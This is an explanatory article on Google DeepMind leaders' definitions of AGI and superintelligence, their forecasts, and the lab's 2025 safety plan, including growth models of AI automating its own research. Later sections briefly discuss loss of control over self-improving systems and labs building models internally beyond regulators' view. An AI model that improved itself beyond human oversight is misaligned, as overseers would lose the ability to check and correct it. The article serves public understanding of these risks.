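# Google DeepMind's leaders on the path from AGI to superintelligence

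## What Hassabis, Legg and their colleagues mean by AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all such tasks. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, expect AGI within a few years and have begun to describe what they think will follow.

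Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. It later merged with Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The laboratory's best-known systems are AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, was chief executive until 5 August 2026, when he stepped down in a restructuring (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), he is now the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Legg is the laboratory's Chief AGI Scientist. They also direct the DeepMind Institute with the Google executive James Manyika. The institute publishes essays on AGI that "should not be read as Google's official view".

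How long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence depends on how both terms are defined. The gap is large if AGI means an AI that can do what an ordinary person can do and superintelligence means one that outperforms whole research fields, but there is almost no gap if AGI means an AI that could have done Einstein's work and superintelligence means one slightly better than the best human. People at DeepMind have used definitions close to each of these. Legg has noticed that when someone gives a very different date for AGI from his, the two of them often mean different things by the word, and sometimes they agree about what will actually happen.

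### Hassabis: everything the human mind can do

In the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. An AI that could do most office jobs but could never have a deep new idea would fall short, because some human brains do have such ideas. The three directors think present systems also fall short because they still fail at some basic tasks. Constantin reports that the directors expect these gaps to close soon.

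Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI can produce deep new ideas by training it only on what people knew in 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. With that cut-off, the model would have to come up with the theory itself. A current model can recite general relativity because the theory appears throughout its training text, so a correct answer from it doesn't show that it can come up with such ideas.

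This is a very good test of originality, but it covers only part of what AGI requires. A system might pass it and still be unable to learn a new job over a few months, which nearly every human can do. A system might also fail for practical reasons. Far less text survives from before 1912 than a modern model trains on, and someone would have to keep every later hint out of the data. So general relativity is best treated as one example from the top of the human range. Testing the rest of the range requires a list of human capabilities, which researchers at Google DeepMind have started to write. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offers a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match, to address what it describes as a lack of empirical grounding.

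### Legg: minimal AGI, full AGI and whatever lies beyond

Legg draws finer distinctions. In a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he used "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do at least the mental tasks we would expect an ordinary person to do. He argued that with a lower bar, an AI could qualify while still failing at things we would expect anyone to do, and that a much higher bar would exclude many people, which is a problem if we think people have general intelligence.

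Legg says "full AGI" comes later, when AI can do everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He distinguishes it from AI that can do what people typically can, because such an AI may lack what those extraordinary feats require. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. The institute's definition, which Legg signed in 2026, also sets a higher bar than what he usually calls AGI. Anyone comparing the two men's forecasts has to correct for their different uses of the term.

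Legg has a definite procedure for minimal AGI, in two phases:

1. Assemble a suite of perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known. The AI has to manage all of them. One failure and it is not a minimal AGI.
2. If it passes, give a team of people a month or two, or longer, to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If it finds such a task, the AI fails. If months of searching turn up nothing, Legg would say that for most practical purposes the thing is done.

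The second phase guards against an AI that has merely learned to pass the suite. It also explains why Legg is impatient with single-task tests. Suleyman, for example, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can make a million. Legg objects that a trading algorithm might do this and be able to do nothing else, while plenty of people would fail.

Legg says he has no procedure for identifying artificial superintelligence (ASI). He says it would have the generality of an AGI but would be "far beyond what humans are capable of reaching". He calls this definition vague, but says every sharper one he has tried has had some significant problem.

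### The 2023 scale: levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg helped to write, gave a sharper definition. It reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and replaced a single threshold with a grid. The grid's axes are performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how many tasks it can do that well. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. They also do not require a body.

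| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
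| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be ASI) |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until Morris and colleagues renamed it in a September 2025 revision. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system's level depends on its performance on *most* tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Expert or even Superhuman at some tasks.

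"Levels of AGI" places Legg's older definition, which is close to minimal AGI, at Level 2. Hassabis's AGI would have to be at least two levels higher, at Level 4 or above, because Einstein was well above the 99th percentile of physicists.

The bottom row of the table, Level 5 or "Superhuman", covers both narrow and general AI. AlphaFold is a narrow example. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists, but it is not a superintelligence because it does only that task. Level 5 General AI, which the paper calls ASI, does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Morris and colleagues add that it might also do things people cannot do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from huge volumes of data, and talking with animals by analysing their calls and body language.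 Any success at such a task counts towards Level 5, because no human can do it.

"Levels of AGI" says little about how fast an AI would move between levels, but it warns that progress may be nonlinear and that an AI that gains the ability to learn new skills may reach the next level particularly quickly. The steps may also be uneven because the levels are based on percentiles, which rank people's performance without measuring how far apart they are. The gap between the 99th percentile and the best person alive may be tiny in one field and enormous in another, so we can't tell how much better an AI still has to get from the fact that it has one level to go.

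The generality axis is the weaker of the two. It has only two columns, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed graded levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two schemes and repeats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the original treats generality as a yes-or-no property. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks a system should be tested on and what share it must pass. They guess that the share is very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Legg's own test is stricter, because a system that fails a single task does not pass.

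### The 2026 bar: better than a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the low threshold for AGI but sets a much higher one for superintelligence (ASI). Legg is one of its fourteen authors. The paper defines AGI as performing at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI. An ASI has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. The paper gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

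The definition limits the human experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools can do more. Without that limit, people could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Experts with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. The authors considered a different threshold, under which a system counts as ASI once a large group of humans working with it does no better than the system alone. They rejected it, partly because it might be far higher and partly because it suggests that people would have become obsolete, even though someone would still have to want the output.

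ASI is compared with groups of people because software can be copied perfectly, which makes it hard to decide what counts as one AI. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so comparing it with one person would be odd. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model.

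Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure of intelligence that Legg published with Marcus Hutter, another of the fourteen authors, in 2007. An agent's score is its performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but Genewein and colleagues use it to describe a continuum from weak systems up to AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which no real computer can run. The formula does not mark a human level, and AGI and ASI are two points on the continuum that people have chosen to label. Genewein and colleagues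 accept that a system at expert level on a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence between the two.

### One system, four verdicts

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that is slightly better than the best physicist at physics, the best novelist at writing novels, and the best human at every other cognitive task.

A system slightly better than the best human in every field would be an AGI by Hassabis's definition, and it should pass the 1911 test if "the best physicist" includes Einstein. Legg would call it a full AGI just heading into superintelligence, because he reserves that term for systems "far beyond" humans. On the 2023 scale it would be an ASI because it outperforms 100% of humans, however small the margin. The scale doesn't require abilities that humans lack, such as talking to dolphins.

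Whether the system meets the 2026 bar depends on how many copies the laboratory can run. Over ten years, 20,000 experts do 200,000 person-years of work, while a single copy working at human speed does about one person-year of work in a year. To match the experts' work in one year, the laboratory would need 200,000 copies at human speed, or 20,000 at ten times human speed. The faster copies would be better, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding copies does not shorten the wait. The copies would also have to cooperate at least as well as the experts do. A forecaster using the 2023 scale could therefore announce superintelligence the day this system appeared, but one using the 2026 bar would first want to know how many copies the available chips could run, how fast they would work and how well they would cooperate.

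### Uneven ability

The example is unrealistic in that no real AI will be slightly better than people at everything. In December 2025 Legg pointed out on the Google DeepMind podcast that models could already speak about 150 languages, more than any person can, and had information about the suburb of the small New Zealand town where he grew up. They were also poor at learning new skills over a long period. They had trouble counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram, or working out that a blue car looks smaller than a red one only because it is further away.

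Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs. But Constantin reports that in September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

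An AI fails Legg's test if there is any ordinary task it cannot do, so it becomes a minimal AGI only when its worst ordinary skill reaches the human level. By then, its best skills will have had years to advance beyond that level. Genewein and colleagues also conclude that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. It will therefore start out partway to superintelligence.

ASI in the 2026 sense means superhuman ability at virtually all tasks, so its date, like AGI's, depends on the skills AI is slowest to acquire. Legg has raised the possibility that the computational complexity of certain problems will keep even a superintelligence from doing much better at them than people do. The order in which AI acquires skills matters too. Morris and colleagues worry about an AI that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. Under the four definitions, an AI could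 also become superhuman at AI research while it still miscounts the lines in a diagram, so the run-up to superintelligence could begin before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

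## When Hassabis and Legg expect AGI, and what they say comes next

Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Legg thinks minimal AGI, which is a lower standard, will probably arrive before 2028. Both expect AI to go well beyond human ability after that, but neither has given a date for superintelligence.

### Hassabis's forecast

In January 2026 Hassabis spoke at Davos alongside Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, the chair reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Hassabis replied that he was still on "the same kind of timeline", and later described that timeline as five to ten years. He was probably speaking loosely, because the two forecasts don't fit together well. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036, and someone who expects AGI in that window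 should give it much less than a 50% chance by 2030.

In May, Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. By October, he was telling the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it would take two to three years, down from the three to five years the magazine gave as his forecast from earlier in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Kanchwala notes that other outlets had reported longer windows, so accounts differ on exactly how his forecast changed.

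If he meant the middle of "five to ten years", which was 2033, his forecast came forward by about four years in nine months, but if he meant even odds by 2030, it came forward by only a year or so. The smaller shift is more likely, because in May he was still saying "around 2030".

### The missing abilities

In January Hassabis listed several things that AI still lacked, including continual learning. He said that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because a model can look something up on the internet, but the model itself does not change and the knowledge is gone after the session. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* also lists long-term planning and more efficient use of context, because a model processes everything in its context while the brain attends to what matters.

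The hardest item was invention. At Davos he said the highest level of scientific creativity was coming up with the question or theory in the first place, as opposed to solving an existing conjecture. He also complained in a Bloomberg interview about AI's uneven ability, because an agent that can do 95% of a task still needs someone to watch it. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of that interview, he thought fewer than five breakthroughs were still necessary. He gave even odds that Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would be enough on their own.

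Hassabis shortened his forecast even though, by his own account, at least two of the January gaps remained. In September, he and the other directors of the DeepMind Institute wrote that AI lacks consistency and creativity, as *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026) reports. In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) noted that his laboratory still had several technical limits to overcome.

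### What Hassabis expects after AGI

Hassabis expected new and perhaps better jobs to make up for the ones that AI disrupts over the next five years or so, but he said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". He thinks the economic problem may be easier to solve than the loss of meaning and purpose that people get from work.

Hassabis has said a little about superintelligence itself, which he thinks could do things that no human can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites. Most of his other predictions are about benefits. In February 2026 he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years (2036 to 2041), with personalised medicine and new sources of energy, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*. He had been bolder in 2025, when he said that AGI would let people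 colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", a claim that Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, called extraordinary. We can't infer much from either date about when he expects superintelligence. Drugs need trials and spacecraft need factories, so the benefits could come years after the AI that makes them possible.

At Davos he said it "remains to be seen" whether AI can go on improving itself without a human in the loop. He could see this working in coding and mathematics, where answers are quick to check. It is harder in natural science, because researchers may have to make and test a compound to check a prediction about how it behaves. Robotics is slower still because the loop includes hardware. He added that in some fields it might take AGI to close the loop at all. If so, self-improvement in those fields could not be how we reach AGI.

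Amodei, on the same stage, expected faster progress. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and found it hard to see how closing the loop could take more than a few years. He agreed that AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training.

Part of this disagreement is about which loop they mean. The need for laboratory experiments is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly become superhuman at chemistry, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will quickly get better at making AI, because AI research consists largely of writing code and running it on chips. Hassabis partly concedes this when he says that coding and mathematics may go first. He asks how far those two can take you in solving the natural sciences but doesn't answer.

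He has also changed how he talks about a "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. In the January interview with Bloomberg, he responded to Elon Musk by calling such talk "very premature". In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". His AGI forecast had hardly changed between the two remarks, even though the second seems to contradict the first. He told Axios that the "foothills" wording was "a little bit provocative" and that he wanted governments and economists to prepare more urgently. He said that the industry had only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive, and that AI was not yet improving on its own.

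### Legg's forecast

Legg's date has barely moved in seventeen years. Accounts differ on when he first gave even odds of AGI by 2028, probably because he arrived at the figure in stages. In a blog post at the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought 2025 was the most likely year, but the average over all the dates he thought possible was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

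When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its halfway point usually comes a little before its average, so an average of 2028 usually means slightly better than even odds by then. In a written interview in 2011, Legg gave 2028 as his 50% date, with a 10% chance by 2018 and 90% by 2050.

Legg based his 2009 forecast on computing power and neuroscience. He expected supercomputers to keep improving exponentially. Hardware would then no longer be the obstacle, and the main question would be whether researchers could find the right algorithms. The brain seemed to use a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and Legg thought each such discovery about the brain narrowed the search for a working design.

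Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely selection bias. Shulman then named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly, and Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

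In the December 2025 interview with Google DeepMind, Legg kept his estimate of even odds by 2028 and specified that it was for minimal AGI. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it could be one or five. Full AGI would come three to six years later. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing the remaining weaknesses. To enable continual learning, for example, he suggested that a model could store new information in a kind of episodic memory and later train it into the underlying network.

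On 25 November 2026, about thirteen months before the start of 2028, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If his earlier "by 2028" included 2028 itself, the new estimate also has an earlier deadline, so he has become more optimistic than the rise from 50% to 65% suggests. The update covers only minimal AGI.

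### Why Legg expects superintelligence

Legg's argument that AI will go far beyond us is about physics. He compares the brain with a large data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

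He thinks it would be strange if human intelligence were the upper limit, since machines have so much more to work with. Cranes already lift more than people can, and he expects machines to surpass people at reasoning too.

This is a good argument that intelligence above the human level is possible. The last row is especially strong because it shows why brains can't simply get bigger. A signal moving at 30 metres per second would need over three seconds to cross a brain 100 metres wide, while light covers that distance in under a microsecond. The power advantage, though, counts only if the software uses the energy well, since the same 200 megawatts would run ten million human brains. Legg explained in a comment under his 2009 post that high frequencies use a lot of energy, and that the brain saves power by running slowly and in parallel.

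We also can't infer from the ratios how long the step to superintelligence will take. Data centres already have these advantages, yet Legg still says AGI is not here. In the same interview he asked whether superintelligence would come "quickly, slowly, never?" and offered no timetable.

Legg was just as unsure in 2011, when his interviewer asked how likely it was that a human-level AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours, days or five years. He declined to give probabilities. He thought it more likely that the people who had built the AI, and understood how it worked, would first scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He said this second stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each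 increase in computing power.

### The two forecasts on one timeline

| Statement | Whose AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, end of 2009 | Roughly human-level | Most likely 2025, average 2028 |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg, December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg, December 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI, so about 2031 to 2034 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Everything the human mind can do | Five to ten years (2031 to 2036), but also 50% by 2030 |
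| Hassabis, May 2026 | The same | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | Two to three years (2028 or 2029) |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

What Hassabis calls AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI, so his forecast should be compared with Legg's range of 2031 to 2034. By that measure they roughly agreed in January, although Hassabis, who has a reputation for caution, seemed at the time to expect AGI later than Legg. By October, Hassabis expected it at least two years earlier than Legg did. Legg may also now expect full AGI sooner. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and full AGI still follows three to six years later, as he estimated, full AGI would arrive between about 2030 and 2033, which is still later than Hassabis expects.

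### How much weight the forecasts can bear

AGI still requires several breakthroughs, and it is odd to date it two or three years away when nobody can schedule them. Suppose that it needs four, and that each has an 80% chance of happening within three years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four in time is only 41%. If it needs two, the chance is 64%. The breakthroughs are probably not independent, and the odds are better than this, since more computing power or better AI researchers would help with all of them. Still, a forecaster who is confident of 2028 or 2029 has to think either that very few breakthroughs are needed or that most of the work on them is done. Hassabis gave some support for the second view in May, when he told Axios he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He has not explained in as much detail why he had brought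 the date forward again by October, and he did not give a probability for the new range.

Both men also work for a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. heise online calls AGI the industry's "fig leaf" for burning billions of dollars. Alphabet's shares rose about 65% in 2025, and its AI models were a large part of their appeal to investors. Hassabis himself has warned against using AGI as a marketing term, with OpenAI in mind.

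A wish to excite investors doesn't explain Legg's dates well, because he published them before DeepMind existed. It doesn't explain Hassabis's very well either, because he could have matched Amodei's forecasts years ago and for most of that time gave longer ones. Selection bias, which Legg mentioned in 2009, is a more serious problem. Most founders of AGI companies already thought AGI was coming, so their agreement is weak evidence. Hassabis also chose the word "singularity" partly to make governments pay attention, so listeners have some reason to wonder whether he chooses his dates with the same aim.

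In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored past forecasts and found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Two of Legg's old side predictions fit this pattern. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020, and Frontier became the first publicly ranked machine to reach that speed in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

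Both predictions were right about the direction, but events came roughly two and a half years later than predicted. A proportional delay would move his 2028 date to the early 2030s, though current models' abilities are much better evidence than two old predictions. None of this tests what either man says about superintelligence, because neither has given a date for it.

### What they want done

At Davos, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even his own timeline would be better for the world, but would take coordination between companies and countries. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own and wished they had five to ten years. Nine months later, Hassabis no longer thought they had that long.

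In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA is the self-regulatory organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Hassabis published the proposal in an essay on X. The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026 with Legg as managing editor, now carries it alongside other people's essays on economic policy and on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. The institute's essays do not represent Google's views, so the proposal is Hassabis's own.

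In October he said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better. Kanchwala notes that this is in tension with his reported warning in Dublin a week earlier that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. The two positions can be compatible, because a specialist body can change its tests every few months, while a law written around today's models may be out of date before it takes effect. But if AGI is two to three years away, there is little time to wait for a better understanding or to set up the body.

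Legg has been more tentative. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow their releases of frontier models without pausing them. Legg told the Financial Times that this was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", as Constantin reports, and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. He doubts that anyone can stop the development of superintelligence while companies and countries compete, so he also wants AI that reasons carefully about ethics before it acts. He hopes its ethical judgement would then improve along with its other abilities. People would have to be able to read that reasoning and check that it reflects what the AI is trying to do.

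Vetting models before release and slowing releases are sensible ways to guard against models that help people build weapons or break into computers. They are less well suited to addressing self-improvement, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing either. The institute's directors list loss of control over future self-improving systems among their concerns. To address this, a standards body would need to see what laboratories are running internally.

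## The 2025 safety paper on AI that speeds up AI research

Google DeepMind has at least the beginnings of a plan for AI that helps to improve itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory intends to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. Legg is one of its thirty authors. The paper presents the laboratory's own approach, unlike the essays of the DeepMind Institute, but its authors call it a research agenda and expect to revise it.

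Designing safeguards requires some picture of future AI, so Shah and colleagues state five assumptions. They assume that developers will keep today's broad approach, in which systems learn from ever more data and computing power, and that AI will not stop at the human level. They also assume that very capable AI could arrive by 2030, that progress could speed up once AI does the research, and that AI's abilities will still grow without large jumps relative to the effort put in.

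### No ceiling at the human level

In the fields where AI first reached human level, it went on to surpass it. The best chess program of 2024 was rated 3643, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player ever, peaked at 2882. With that gap, the program should score 98.8% of the points against him. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable people, and found none.

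Games are a favorable example because a program can play itself millions of times and always learns who won. Writing a novel or setting foreign policy doesn't provide such clear feedback. Shah and colleagues also argue that AI with only human-level skills could still achieve more than humans do, if it ran in much greater numbers and at much higher speed.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls it plausible that Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile level of the 2023 scale, will arrive by 2030. Best of AI, a site that summarised TechCrunch's coverage of the paper, overstated this as a prediction. The forecasts cited in the paper vary widely. For example, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in the 2023 survey that date moved to 2047. The paper's conclusion is that a laboratory needs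 safeguards it could put in place at short notice. That advice looks better now than it did in 2025, because Hassabis's latest forecast for an AGI at least as capable is 2028 or 2029.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people still define AGI too loosely to evaluate it scientifically (Fortune, 2025). A Google spokesperson replied that the safeguards suit more than one definition. That is fair about the safeguards, since a company can monitor an AI whatever anyone calls it. But it doesn't help with the date, because the 2023 scale doesn't specify which tasks count.

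### Fast in calendar time, smooth in research effort

Shah and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate drastically, and they also assume "approximate continuity", which means that general ability makes no large jumps. These assumptions are compatible because the first concerns progress over calendar time, while the second concerns progress relative to inputs such as compute and research effort.

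Approximate continuity is a claim only about how AI ability grows with research effort, not about how it grows over time. Suppose a laboratory's human researchers would need ten years to get from one model to a far better one, with ten intermediate models along the way, but automated researchers do the same work in six months. Ability would shoot up on a graph against time, but on a graph against research effort it would climb through the same ten steps as before, because the automated researchers' work counts as effort too.

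The plan depends on this assumption because the plan works by trial and error. A laboratory tests each generation of AI, finds out which safeguards fail, and fixes them before the next generation. This can still work if surprises are rare, moderate in size and confined to one skill, but it would fail if AI went from a chatbot to a system that can do every job in a single step.

The evidence from existing models is fairly good. Average scores across many tests rise predictably with computing power. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute that went into the model. Scores on single skills are less predictable. They jumped dramatically with GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and with GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, though in both cases training compute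 had grown about tenfold or more.

Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tasks are scored. An AI that gets each step of a twenty-step task right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of the tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. The AI's skill can therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Shah and colleagues admit that this explanation is of limited reassurance, because people usually care whether the whole task gets done.

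Even if approximate continuity holds, it gives less protection than it seems to. In the example above, the laboratory would have about 18 days, instead of the year it used to have, to test each intermediate model and repair its safeguards. Shah and colleagues accept this and answer that AI must eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in safety research too.

### When does automated research speed up?

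Whether automated research would accelerate depends on a race between two effects. Better software provides more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Shah and colleagues describe the race with a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which Ege Erdil and colleagues applied to software in 2024:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research into improving the software, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. λ measures how much adding research speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress, while at lower values some of the extra work is wasted.

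Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so I = cA. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. If r is greater than 1, meaning λ is larger than β, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

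Here λ = 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take one year. The table illustrates the equation and is not a forecast by Shah and colleagues.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 6.8 years | 20.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |

The early doublings look similar across the rows, so it would be hard to tell from the first year or two which row we were in. Later the rows differ enormously. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 9.2 years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out has to stop the growth, and the model can't show how far software would improve before then.

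Erdil and colleagues' best data came from computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That makes a slowdown more likely than not, but 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In four other fields, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, their median estimates were above 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. None of these estimates covers the development of frontier language models, where good estimates are hard to get. Shah and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic growth is plausible, and such data can't support a much stronger conclusion.

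They also point out two simplifications in the model. Treating thinking as the only input to research overstates growth, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The model also holds the stock of chips fixed, which understates growth because companies keep buying more.

To get from the model to superintelligence, we also have to assume that intelligence keeps rising with the effective compute used in training. A is efficiency, and a rise in efficiency by itself guarantees only that the same chips can run more copies of an AI.

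### What economists and AI researchers expected

Shah and colleagues also cite a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to about all of it. Davidson's median was three years, during which effective compute would grow 10,000-fold. According to Shah and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight months. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in about 3.8 years, not much longer than Davidson's median.

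AI researchers were more cautious about predicting an explosion. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines surpassing people at every task. But most respondents also gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. The longer window may partly explain the difference between the two answers.

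Many economists expected AI to have very little effect on economic growth. William Nordhaus looked for signs of a coming takeoff in economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. These findings are good reasons not to expect a new technology to transform the economy at once, but they are weaker evidence about AI research itself. A laboratory could automate its own research, and even build a superintelligence, before farms, hospitals and building sites had changed enough to affect national output.

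### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

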